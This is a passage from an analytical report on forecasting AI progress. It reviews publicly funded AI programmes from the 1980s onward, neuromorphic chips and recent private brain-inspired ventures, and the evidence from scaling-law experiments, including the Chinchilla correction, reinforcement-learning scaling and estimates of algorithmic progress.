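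This example is a good reason to keep funding basic research, but it is little help in forecasting. Anyone can defend a programme without results by saying that the results are still to come, and research that takes 50 years to prove useful doesn't help predict what AI will do in 2030. The example is also chosen in hindsight, because people remember the discovery that proved useful and forget the many that didn't.

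The fall in the BRAIN Initiative's budget in 2024 could eventually provide better evidence than any of these histories, because it followed a schedule Congress set in 2016 and wasn't a reaction to disappointing science. Researchers could compare laboratories that depended heavily on the initiative with similar ones that had other NIH grants, and count how many methods from each group AI developers later adopted. They would need a large sample because such methods are rare, and with the usual delays they might have to wait until well into the 2030s.

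## Records of publicly funded AI and brain-like computing

The large brain programmes mostly had aims other than AI, so they are a weak test of whether funding produces progress in AI. Other funders aimed directly at intelligent machines. In the United States, the field's early growth depended largely on public money, most of it from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The two largest programmes of the 1980s missed their main goals, while some much smaller grants supported the neural networks behind today's AI. The small grants look cheap partly because others had already paid for the computers and the data, so their success doesn't show that the size of the budget is unimportant.

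### Two large programmes of the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason. The project used logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules (for example, that a parent's parent is a grandparent) and the computer searches for what follows from them. New machines with many processors would explore many chains of reasoning at once. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, over ten years and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

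The Fifth Generation project's machines reached about 150 million logical inferences a second, within the range the planners had predicted, but their applications never got beyond demonstrations. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the project a disastrous failure and reports that the market showed little interest even when the ministry gave the software away. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that the goal was always basic research for the whole world, not commercial success. That is a fair answer to the complaint about sales, but it says little about AI progress, since today's leading systems owe little to logic programming. A better defence is that the project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, as a New York Times article reproduced by San José State University suggested.

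The choice of method explains most of the disappointment. A logic program can work only from what somebody has written into it, so a faster machine just draws more conclusions from the same facts. The special hardware also had to compete with ordinary processors, which improved every year and ran the languages programmers already used.

American officials used the Japanese project to argue for one of their own. DARPA spent almost exactly $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). That would be between $2.5 billion and $3 billion today. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding, so it is neither an official account nor a hostile one.

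Under the plan, better chips would make new kinds of computer possible, the computers would run AI software, and the software would go into three military systems: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle planner for the navy. The AI software relied mainly on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The plan needed a general expert system that engineers could adapt to any job, but they only managed to build good ones for single jobs. Computer vision was also a disappointment. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

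Other parts of the programme did well. Speech recognition met or exceeded the 1983 goals, and the navy got two usable planning systems. Some people credit DART, a piece of logistics software, with saving enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme spent on AI, though Roland and Shiman report this without giving figures.

Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long, and describe damaging budget cuts in 1986 and 1987. Steadier management would probably have made the programme tidier, but it's hard to see how it would have produced a general expert system. For forecasting, it matters more that computers became dramatically faster during the programme while AI software lagged far behind. The faster computers didn't bring machine intelligence because hand-written rules don't get better when they run faster.

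The vehicle work also led to NavLab, a Carnegie Mellon University van that hinted at a different approach. In the late 1980s it drove itself along a 400-metre path at half a metre a second, controlled by ALVINN, a small neural network that had learned to steer from simulated pictures of roads.

### The Lighthill cuts

The British government took money away from AI research. In the early 1970s, AI researchers at Edinburgh wanted the Science Research Council to buy them a DEC-10, the American computer most of their US colleagues used. The council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an unbiased view of the field, according to the background published with Lighthill (1973), in *Lighthill 1973 Report*. McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill, an authority on fluid dynamics, claimed no previous acquaintance with AI.

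Lighthill accepted the value of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain. He objected to the work in between, especially on general-purpose robots. His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot has ten choices at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans, and a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. This was a good argument against programs that search blindly and a fair reason to doubt that faster computers would make them practical, but it did not apply to methods that learn which options are worth considering.

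According to the historian Jon Agar's study *What is science for?* (2020), the report wasn't entirely independent, because the council had given it some initial direction. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticism to a lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

The council then reduced its support, and the Edinburgh group broke up. Histories tend to describe the cuts as severe without giving a total, so nobody can calculate how much progress was lost per pound cut. American AI funding also fell in the mid-1970s, which makes the effect of the British decision even harder to isolate. Britain reversed course in 1983 in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, launching the Alvey programme with about £200 million of public money and £150 million from industry. Treleaven argues in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the Japanese project's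 main effect abroad was to change how governments organized research, by bringing companies and universities together.

Geoffrey Hinton's career suggests that the cuts moved some AI research abroad. He took his doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1978, went to Sussex, and then left for San Diego and Carnegie Mellon, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*. The field still benefited from his work, though Britain lost much of that benefit. A country's budget may therefore be a good predictor of where AI research happens but a poor predictor of how fast the whole field advances.

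### Small grants for neural networks

In San Diego, Hinton joined the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland in what became the parallel distributed processing (PDP) group. They used networks of simple, neuron-like units to try to explain how people think. The National Science Foundation funded early work on perception, and the Sloan Foundation paid to bring the young researchers together, according to the Golden Goose Award's *AWARDEES*.

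The System Development Foundation, whose money came from a computing company, was a more adventurous funder. According to Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*, it set out to give away everything it had and made most of its grants between 1980 and 1988. Its representative told Hinton by phone that it was looking for ideas that would probably fail or take many years to succeed, according to a profile quoted by Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015).

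The US Navy also contributed, through the Office of Naval Research's programmes on personnel and training. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) list these contracts and thank the foundation in a chapter on how children learn the past tense of English verbs. They give contract numbers but no amounts, so the group's total cost remains uncertain. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation, again thanking the foundation and the navy. Backpropagation works backwards from the error in a network's output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Almost all neural networks now learn this way, though the navy's 1985 training budget would have given a forecaster no reason to expect it.

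Success attracted larger sums. According to Popular Science's *From the archives*, a DARPA study recommended spending $400 million on neural networks over eight years. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the agency announced $33 million over 17 months in November 1988. This was about $23 million a year, less than half the recommended rate but surely far more than the PDP group had. Interest still faded in the 1990s, when other methods did as well on the small datasets of the time and were easier to train.

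The next important grant came from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that gets most of its money from governments. In 2004 it started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton directed until 2013. The programme cost about $10 million over ten years, presumably in Canadian dollars, or roughly a hundredth of what Strategic Computing had cost. Much of its value came from regular meetings between scattered researchers whose work was out of fashion. CIFAR (2024) credits its support with helping to change opinion about neural networks, which is plausible, although CIFAR has an interest in saying so. DARPA also began funding deep learning, through its own programme, in 2010, according to DARPA's *Deep Learning*.

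In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, AlexNet, in a competition to name the objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. Google bought the three researchers' company in 2013, reportedly for $44 million, several times the total cost of the CIFAR programme.

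AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards that gamers could buy for a little over $500 each. At 30% of their peak speed, the training compute was about

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 × 86,400 × 0.3 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

around a billionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. In 1988, when DARPA announced its $33 million, a top supercomputer such as the Cray Y-MP could do about 2.7 billion operations a second at best. It would have needed more than five years for the same training run. Even the full $400 million might have bought good theory and no AlexNet.

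The $10 million therefore understates the cost of the result. Gamers had paid for decades of improvement in graphics chips. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, which other researchers had built with the help of nearly 50,000 paid online workers. Universities paid the professors. CIFAR supplied the missing support for an unpopular idea at about the time when the compute and data the idea needed were becoming cheap.

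The funders were only partly right about which technique would win. Around 2006, Hinton's group revived interest in deep networks by first training them on unlabelled data, and DARPA's 2010 programme also focused on unlabelled data. But AlexNet was trained only on labelled images.

### How a spiking chip computes

Neuromorphic chips take the likeness to the brain further than AlexNet did. The units of an ordinary network pass numbers to one another, but those of a spiking network send brief, identical pulses called spikes. In a common version, each neuron keeps a running total V, and at every time step the chip updates it:

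V ← λV + Σ wᵢsᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the weight, or strength, of connection i, and sᵢ is 1 if a spike has just arrived on that connection and 0 if not. The number λ is slightly below 1, so old input leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V returns to zero.

The design can save energy because a connection needs computation only when a spike arrives, and then only an addition rather than a multiplication. The chip also saves energy by storing the weights beside the neurons that use them, whereas a graphics chip spends much of its energy fetching numbers from separate memory.

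The first saving depends on how often the neurons fire. Suppose an answer takes 20 time steps. If 2% of the neurons fire at each step, the chip does 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 additions per connection, compared with one multiplication and one addition in an ordinary network. If 20% fire, it does four additions per connection, and most of the saving is gone.

DARPA put roughly $100 million into brain-like chips through its SyNAPSE programme, which began in 2008. IBM received about $53 million of it and set a long-term goal of building a machine with ten billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that uses one kilowatt. Its TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses and used about 70 milliwatts, which is very little for a chip with 5.4 billion transistors.

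Europe built two machines with support from the Human Brain Project. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, cost about £15 million and links a million small conventional processors that simulate neurons in software. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits whose voltages follow the equations of a neuron and which run thousands of times faster than living tissue. Intel has funded its own series of chips, Loihi, since 2017 but has not published the cost.

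### Measured energy savings

Reported savings range from enormous to nothing, mostly because the comparisons differ:

| Chip | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | Running a spiking test network | The same network simulated on an ordinary processor | About 176,000 times less energy per synaptic event |
| Loihi | Recognizing a spoken phrase | A graphics chip handling one clip at a time | About 100 times less energy |
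| Loihi | Recognizing a spoken phrase | A small AI chip for portable devices | About 5 times less energy |
| SpiNNaker | Simulating a small piece of cortex | A conventional computer cluster | About the same energy |

The TrueNorth figure comes from Merolla and colleagues (2014), who built the chip. The measurement is correct, but few customers want to simulate spikes, which ordinary processors do very badly. Someone who just wants to classify pictures would run an ordinary network on an ordinary processor.

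Blouw and colleagues (2019) made the more useful comparison for Loihi, since all the chips did the same job equally accurately. But the graphics chip is far more efficient when it processes many clips at once, as it would in a data centre. Loihi's real advantage is probably closer to the one it had over a rival portable chip, which was five times less efficient. That advantage is valuable in a device that listens all day on a small battery.

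In a test by van Albada and colleagues (2018), SpiNNaker had to run 20 times slower than real time to stay accurate, a disappointing result for a machine built to simulate brain tissue. Other researchers later reorganized the software so that the same model ran in real time and used much less energy.

In a 2021 survey of results with Loihi, Davies and colleagues at Intel found large gains on some problems suited to spiking networks, such as certain kinds of search and optimization, but "modest if any benefit" for conventional deep networks, which include frontier models.

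### Why frontier models are trained on other chips

Backpropagation requires calculating how a slight change in each weight would change the output. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a slight change usually has no effect, except at the threshold, where the effect is sudden. Researchers get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during training. This works, but they normally train on graphics chips and then copy the weights to the neuromorphic chip. IBM trained its best image classifiers for TrueNorth on ordinary hardware in much the same way.

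Analogue designs have a similar difficulty. Ward-Foxton notes in *Rain Neuromorphics Gains Funding to Advance AI Chip Development* that current analogue computing is incompatible with backpropagation, so Rain, an American start-up, adopted a different learning rule.

Size is another obstacle. Hala Point, which Intel delivered in 2024, has 1,152 chips and 128 billion synapses. One version of Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, more than three times as many. Training also makes very small adjustments to each weight, and synapses that store only a few bits can't record them.

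Large-scale training loses little without spikes. A graphics chip fetches a weight once and uses it for thousands of training examples, so fetching takes little time or energy per example. Companies have also spent years writing software for these chips. A spiking chip would have to be much better to make up for losing both advantages, and nobody has tested this by training a frontier model on one.

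IBM dropped spikes in NorthPole, its successor to TrueNorth. The chip keeps one idea from the brain, placing memory next to the arithmetic, but it runs ordinary neural networks, and only after they have been trained. In 2023 IBM reported that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with similar technology.

### Private bets on the brain

Brain-inspired AI has recently attracted private funding on a larger scale than SyNAPSE had. Astera, a research institute co-founded by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has committed over $1 billion in the coming decade to AI based on principles of the brain (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). It had already promised at least $600 million over a decade for neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognizes faces (Astera, 2025). The announcements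 don't make clear whether the sums overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

McCaleb argues that nearly everyone is scaling up the same kind of network, which leaves other ideas underexplored. He also argues that brains learn continuously and from few examples, while today's models do not. The argument about neglect is stronger, since even an idea that will probably fail can be worth a small sum. The weaknesses of current models are a weaker reason to wait ten years for an alternative, because ordinary methods may fix them first.

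Flourish, a start-up with its own neuroscience laboratory, raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. It plans to study cortical columns, groups of neurons that may be a basic unit of the cortex, and reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Its goal is close to the original goal of MICrONS, but Flourish has about five times as much money.

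Unconventional AI, which aims to make chips 1,000 times more energy-efficient than current ones, raised $475 million in December 2025, about two months after its founding. A conventional chip calculates a system's behavior number by number. The company's founder, Naveen Rao, wants circuits whose physical behavior performs the computation, much as engineers can test a car in a wind tunnel without calculating the airflow, according to 최 (2026), in *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’*. Rao expected research to take three years, but by October 2026 the company had a first test chip and had nearly finished a second. He credits AI tools for the fast progress, according to Reuters' *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*. A test chip is still far from a thousandfold saving. Rain claimed the same factor when it raised $25 million, and its test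 chip had 10,000 neurons.

In smaller rounds, CyberSwarm raised $50 million for chips that store and process information in the same place, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup de inteligență artificială fondat de un român atrage finanțare*, and The Biological Computing Co. (2026) raised $25 million to connect living neurons to AI models. The four start-ups' rounds total $1.05 billion, about half a day's combined spending by the four corporations that spend the most.

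Investors often point out that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Flourish says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much, or about 600 watts. A brain holds one conversation at a time, but if the card served 50 people at once, it would use 12 watts per person.

It's also unclear how much a more efficient chip would speed up AI. Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy makes up only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a frontier model. But Rao argues that power is becoming the main limit on data centres, and that raising electricity production by even 10% to 20% takes 20 years. If he is right, more efficient chips would let a company run more of them on the power it has, which would be worth far more than the savings on its electricity bill.

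### How much AI owes to neuroscience

These bets reflect an old disagreement about where AI's good ideas come from. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and trained as a neuroscientist, argued for drawing on the brain with three colleagues in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They trace neural networks and reinforcement learning to research on brains and animal behaviour. Their newer examples include DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015, which stored its past experiences and trained on random samples of them, much as the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, seems to replay the day's events during sleep. They also argue that neuroscience can help validate methods, because engineers have a reason to persist with a method if the brain uses it.

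In *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors argue that animals are still far better than machines at moving about and coping with an unpredictable world, and that these abilities took much longer to evolve than language did. They call for large investments in research that joins neuroscience and AI. Such investments would fund the work of several of them, including Tsao, who now leads neuroscience at Astera. The paper is therefore partly a funding appeal, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

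In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first tried to build in human knowledge, but simpler methods based on search or learning eventually did better. These methods improved as computers got faster. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods that can discover complexity on their own.

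The two sides disagree less than it seems. Sutton's examples are mostly about human knowledge, such as a chess master's rules, and a learning rule copied from neurons could be the kind of general method he recommends. His best-known work grew partly out of theories of how animals learn. His argument does count against copying the brain's detailed structure, since that structure may be full of the complexity he wants machines to find by themselves. A wiring map of the cortex would be much more useful to AI if it revealed a simple rule than if every part turned out to be different.

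It is hard to establish whether a particular AI method came from neuroscience. Long-Ji Lin used replay in reinforcement learning in the early 1990s to get more learning out of each experience, and engineers might have kept using it even if nobody had ever recorded from a hippocampus. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Its title uses a word from psychology, but the paper builds on earlier work in machine translation and cites essentially no neuroscience.

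Citation counts could in principle show some of what AI has taken from brain research, but the closest studies measure influence in the opposite direction, from AI to neuroscience. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) finds that AI research within neuroscience draws heavily on computer science, engineering and mathematics, and has become more separate from the rest of the field. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) finds that AI-related papers spread less widely through neuroscience than other papers do. Citation counts would also miss the earliest influences, because an engineer who trains a neural network today has no reason to cite the 1940s biology that inspired the first ones.

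The ideas that AI is documented to have taken from neuroscience are mostly decades old, and AI companies can use them without funding new neuroscience. Current spending on brain research is therefore a poor predictor of AI progress over the next few years, even if Hassabis is right about the history. A new learning rule from one of the private laboratories could change this. The first sign would probably be a small model that learns much more than comparable models from the same data and compute. Outsiders could test such a model long before anyone built a large one.

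## Controlled experiments on scale

In a scaling experiment, researchers train the same kind of model many times with different amounts of compute and keep nearly everything else the same. This lets them see what would have happened with a different budget, which the history of a funded programme can't show. These experiments are the best evidence that more compute makes a model better. But most of them measure how well a model predicts text, which is a poor guide to when it will be able to do a particular job.

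### How a scaling experiment works

Researchers choose a design, usually a transformer, and train it at many sizes on different amounts of text. They then test each model on text it hasn't seen and calculate its loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next).

A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. The researchers fit a scaling law to the results and predict the loss of a model larger than any they have trained. They can test the prediction by training that larger model, but this is the most expensive step, so few studies train one much larger than the models used for the fit.

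In the best-known early experiments, described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in parameters, text and compute, so each successive doubling of any one of them lowered it by a constant percentage. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5% if there was enough text, and ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. The network's shape had little effect, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

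Based on these results, Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. A later model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion parameters and trained on even less text.

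### The Chinchilla correction

Earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as much of each.

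Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the network is. Engineers start with large adjustments and shrink them on a schedule, so that the network settles by the end of training. The OpenAI team used the same schedule for every model. If training stops partway through a long schedule, the adjustments are still too large, and the loss is higher than with a shorter schedule. This made training on smaller amounts of text look worse than it was and distorted the estimate of how much text a larger budget needs. Many of OpenAI's models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

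DeepMind tested its advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on which guessing scores 25%, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The test was demanding because it used about 190 times the largest compute budget in one of the three sets of experiments behind the advice. But it was only one comparison, and DeepMind also made a few other small changes to the training method.

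Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

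The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens,

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer with 100 times the compute could use ten times the parameters and ten times the text:

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

With 100 times the compute, the geometric mean of the probability that the model assigns to the right token would rise from about 14% to 16%, and the most it could reach is 18%. That would halve the avoidable part of the loss, and halving it again would take another 100 times the compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the cost of training keeps growing 3.5-fold, each halving takes just under three years and makes the largest run about 36 times as expensive.

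Small differences in loss can matter a lot, so these returns may be better than they look. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

### Errors in the constants

The constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The formula with its published constants fitted these points badly. DeepMind had also reported so little uncertainty about how to divide compute that justifying the figure would have taken about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. They had also rounded the constants too heavily.

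The corrected constants change the worked example:

| Model | Loss with the 2022 constants | Loss with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters and text | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two sets of constants give nearly the same losses for models that DeepMind had trained, but the results differ more for larger models. With the 2022 constants, 100 times the compute gives a loss slightly below the corrected formula's minimum for any amount of compute. That minimum has a standard error of 0.03, so it is too uncertain to treat as a hard limit, but the difference shows that a formula that fits existing models well can quickly become doubtful when used to forecast larger ones.

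The correction did not change the practical advice. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, as DeepMind's other two methods did, whereas the 2022 constants imply about 70. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, so developers who care about running costs still train on more tokens per parameter.

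The correction was also valuable software progress. To match Chinchilla, a model with Gopher's proportions would need about four times as much compute according to the 2022 constants, or a little over twice as much according to the corrected ones. DeepMind achieved this by dividing the same compute budget differently, and anyone who read the paper could do the same. An analyst who recorded only training compute would have seen no difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

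### Why loss is a poor guide to ability

Loss does not directly measure the abilities people want from a model. It is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower it by predicting ordinary phrases better without improving at mathematics. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied collection, but it did worse on four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

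A smooth improvement can also look sudden. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer, and each digit has the same independent chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the whole answer is right about 3% of the time. At 90%, it is right 35% of the time, and at 98%, 82%. Someone who tests only for complete answers will see almost no correct answers and then a rapid rise, even if the model has been improving steadily.

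Researchers disagree about how much this explains. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) summarizes the dispute. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, where models do no better than chance on a task, or show no trend, until they reach a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that scoring the tasks differently can make some of these jumps disappear, as counting correct digits would in the example. Later work found that other jumps remain even when the scoring is changed.

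For a customer who needs the entire number to be correct, the jump is real however researchers score it. A forecaster needs to know whether another measurement would have given advance warning of the jump. A smooth measure is much less useful if it is found only after the ability has appeared.

Lourie and colleagues also counted how often task scores follow a clean trend. They took 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and compared each model's score with its loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell as models got better at predicting text, rose and then fell, varied too much to reveal a pattern, or showed no trend.

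Even a clear trend may not be replicated in another laboratory. Two research groups trained models on the same collection of web text, but on a set of common-sense questions, one group's models improved steadily and the other's did not. The groups' experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The choice of test text also matters. On one reading task, which training data looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

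This is a serious problem for anyone predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job, but it matters less for broad indices. A scale like the ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, so irregularities in separate tasks partly cancel out, and Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Many of the models in the reanalysis were also small, with a billion parameters or fewer in one of the two studies, and a model that can barely do a task produces noisy scores. The 39% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for frontier models on tasks they can partly do, but nobody has shown by how much.

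### Scaling reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own, and they have a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study them, mostly on a model with eight billion parameters. The model practised on mathematics problems with answers a computer could check. The researchers kept 1,000 problems aside and measured the share of attempts on them that succeeded, the pass rate. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

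pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^b).

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning so far, M is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, b was about 2 for the best recipe, which means the model achieves 90% of its possible gain at three times M and 99% at ten times M. After that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes the recipe, the model or the problems.

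In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000. The prediction was very close, but the test was easier than Chinchilla's because it only doubled the compute. A company that used the curve to predict the result of a run 100 times larger would be extrapolating far beyond the range anyone has tested.

The ceiling depends heavily on the recipe. When the researchers used more precise arithmetic in one part of an early version, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs of their final recipe differed by only about two percentage points. If the fitted curves are right, the less precise version could not have reached 61% with any amount of compute. The same change made little difference to the small model after they added their other improvements, so it is hard to say how much any one fix helps.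 Some methods also did better at small budgets but worse at large ones, so a company that chose its method from small tests alone could waste most of a large budget.

Reinforcement learning also works better when it starts from a better model. A larger model with 16 expert subnetworks passed the small model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore complement each other, and a company that spends only on reinforcement learning will get less for its money.

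These experiments also help explain why models could improve quickly in 2024 and 2025 without much growth in total training compute. For its R1-Zero model, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Multiplying that amount by ten raises total training compute by only about a third, but multiplying it by ten again would make the total about 3.5 times larger. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models, but continuing to do so would become expensive for any company.

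### More compute for each answer

A developer can also let a reasoning model use more compute on each question. Khatri and colleagues compared training limits of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens per attempt. The 32,000-token limit slowed early progress but led to a higher performance ceiling. After training, the developer also pays for longer answers every time a customer uses the model.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the change from conventional models to reasoning models gave a gain equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute.

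Another method is to let the model try many times. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a 5% chance per attempt, ten attempts raise the chance of success to 40% and 100 attempts raise it to over 99%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and someone still has to recognize the right answer. Like reinforcement learning, the method works best where a computer can check the answers.

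A benchmark score depends partly on how much the tester spends on each question. If a laboratory doubles its score by spending 50 times as much per answer, a study that looks only at training compute will attribute the improvement to better methods. Forecasters need to fix the budget per question before comparing models, or include it as another input.

### Retraining older designs

The scaling experiments described so far mostly vary compute and measure the effect. Gundlach and colleagues studied how much compute better designs save. They retrained older designs alongside modern ones so they could compare them directly instead of inferring the difference from published models.

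Researchers first removed recent improvements from a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Removing a newer activation function, the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output, increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. Removing a better way to represent word order increased it by a factor of 1.44. Combined with the results for two other changes, these measurements implied a total factor of 3.43. But when the researchers reversed all four changes at once, the compute needed rose by a factor of only 1.33. An old component probably works worse in a modern design than it did among other old components, so combining the results of separate tests exaggerates progress.

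Such small gains can't explain much of the 22,000-fold improvement that an earlier study of published models had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The researchers found that the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the networks that dominated language processing before 2017, explains more of it. An LSTM processes text in order and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can access earlier words directly. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

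The transformer's advantage grew because its loss fell faster as compute increased. The researchers extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier of 2023, and combined three sources of improvement:

725 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 7,000.

The 725 is the gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, the 3.7 comes from DeepMind's advice about network size and text, and the 2.6 covers everything else the researchers counted. The total is about a third of the earlier estimate, and they suggest that better data, better ways to split text into tokens or many small improvements could explain the rest. By this calculation, most of the software progress of that decade came from the transformer, which became more valuable as companies bought more compute.

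If this is right, treating compute and software as separate causes of progress is misleading. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year simply because the largest training runs keep growing. Measured against another transformer, the same sequence of models shows no software progress. If compute grew more slowly, measured software progress would then slow too, even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate. The discovery of new ideas could also slow, since a design that will be far better at large scale may look no better than existing designs, or even worse, in a small test.

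The main objection is that the experiments were tiny. Epoch AI points out that none used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷, so an estimate for 10²³ extends the results by at least five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the growth rate changes the estimate a lot. A line through the two measurements for the transformer implies that its advantage grows in proportion to compute to the power of 0.42, which gives a gain of about 14,000 at 10²³ FLOP. If the exponent above the measured range were 0.35, the gain would be about 5,000.

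The researchers also acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap between the two designs, because engineers have spent years learning to scale up transformers and far less time on large LSTMs.

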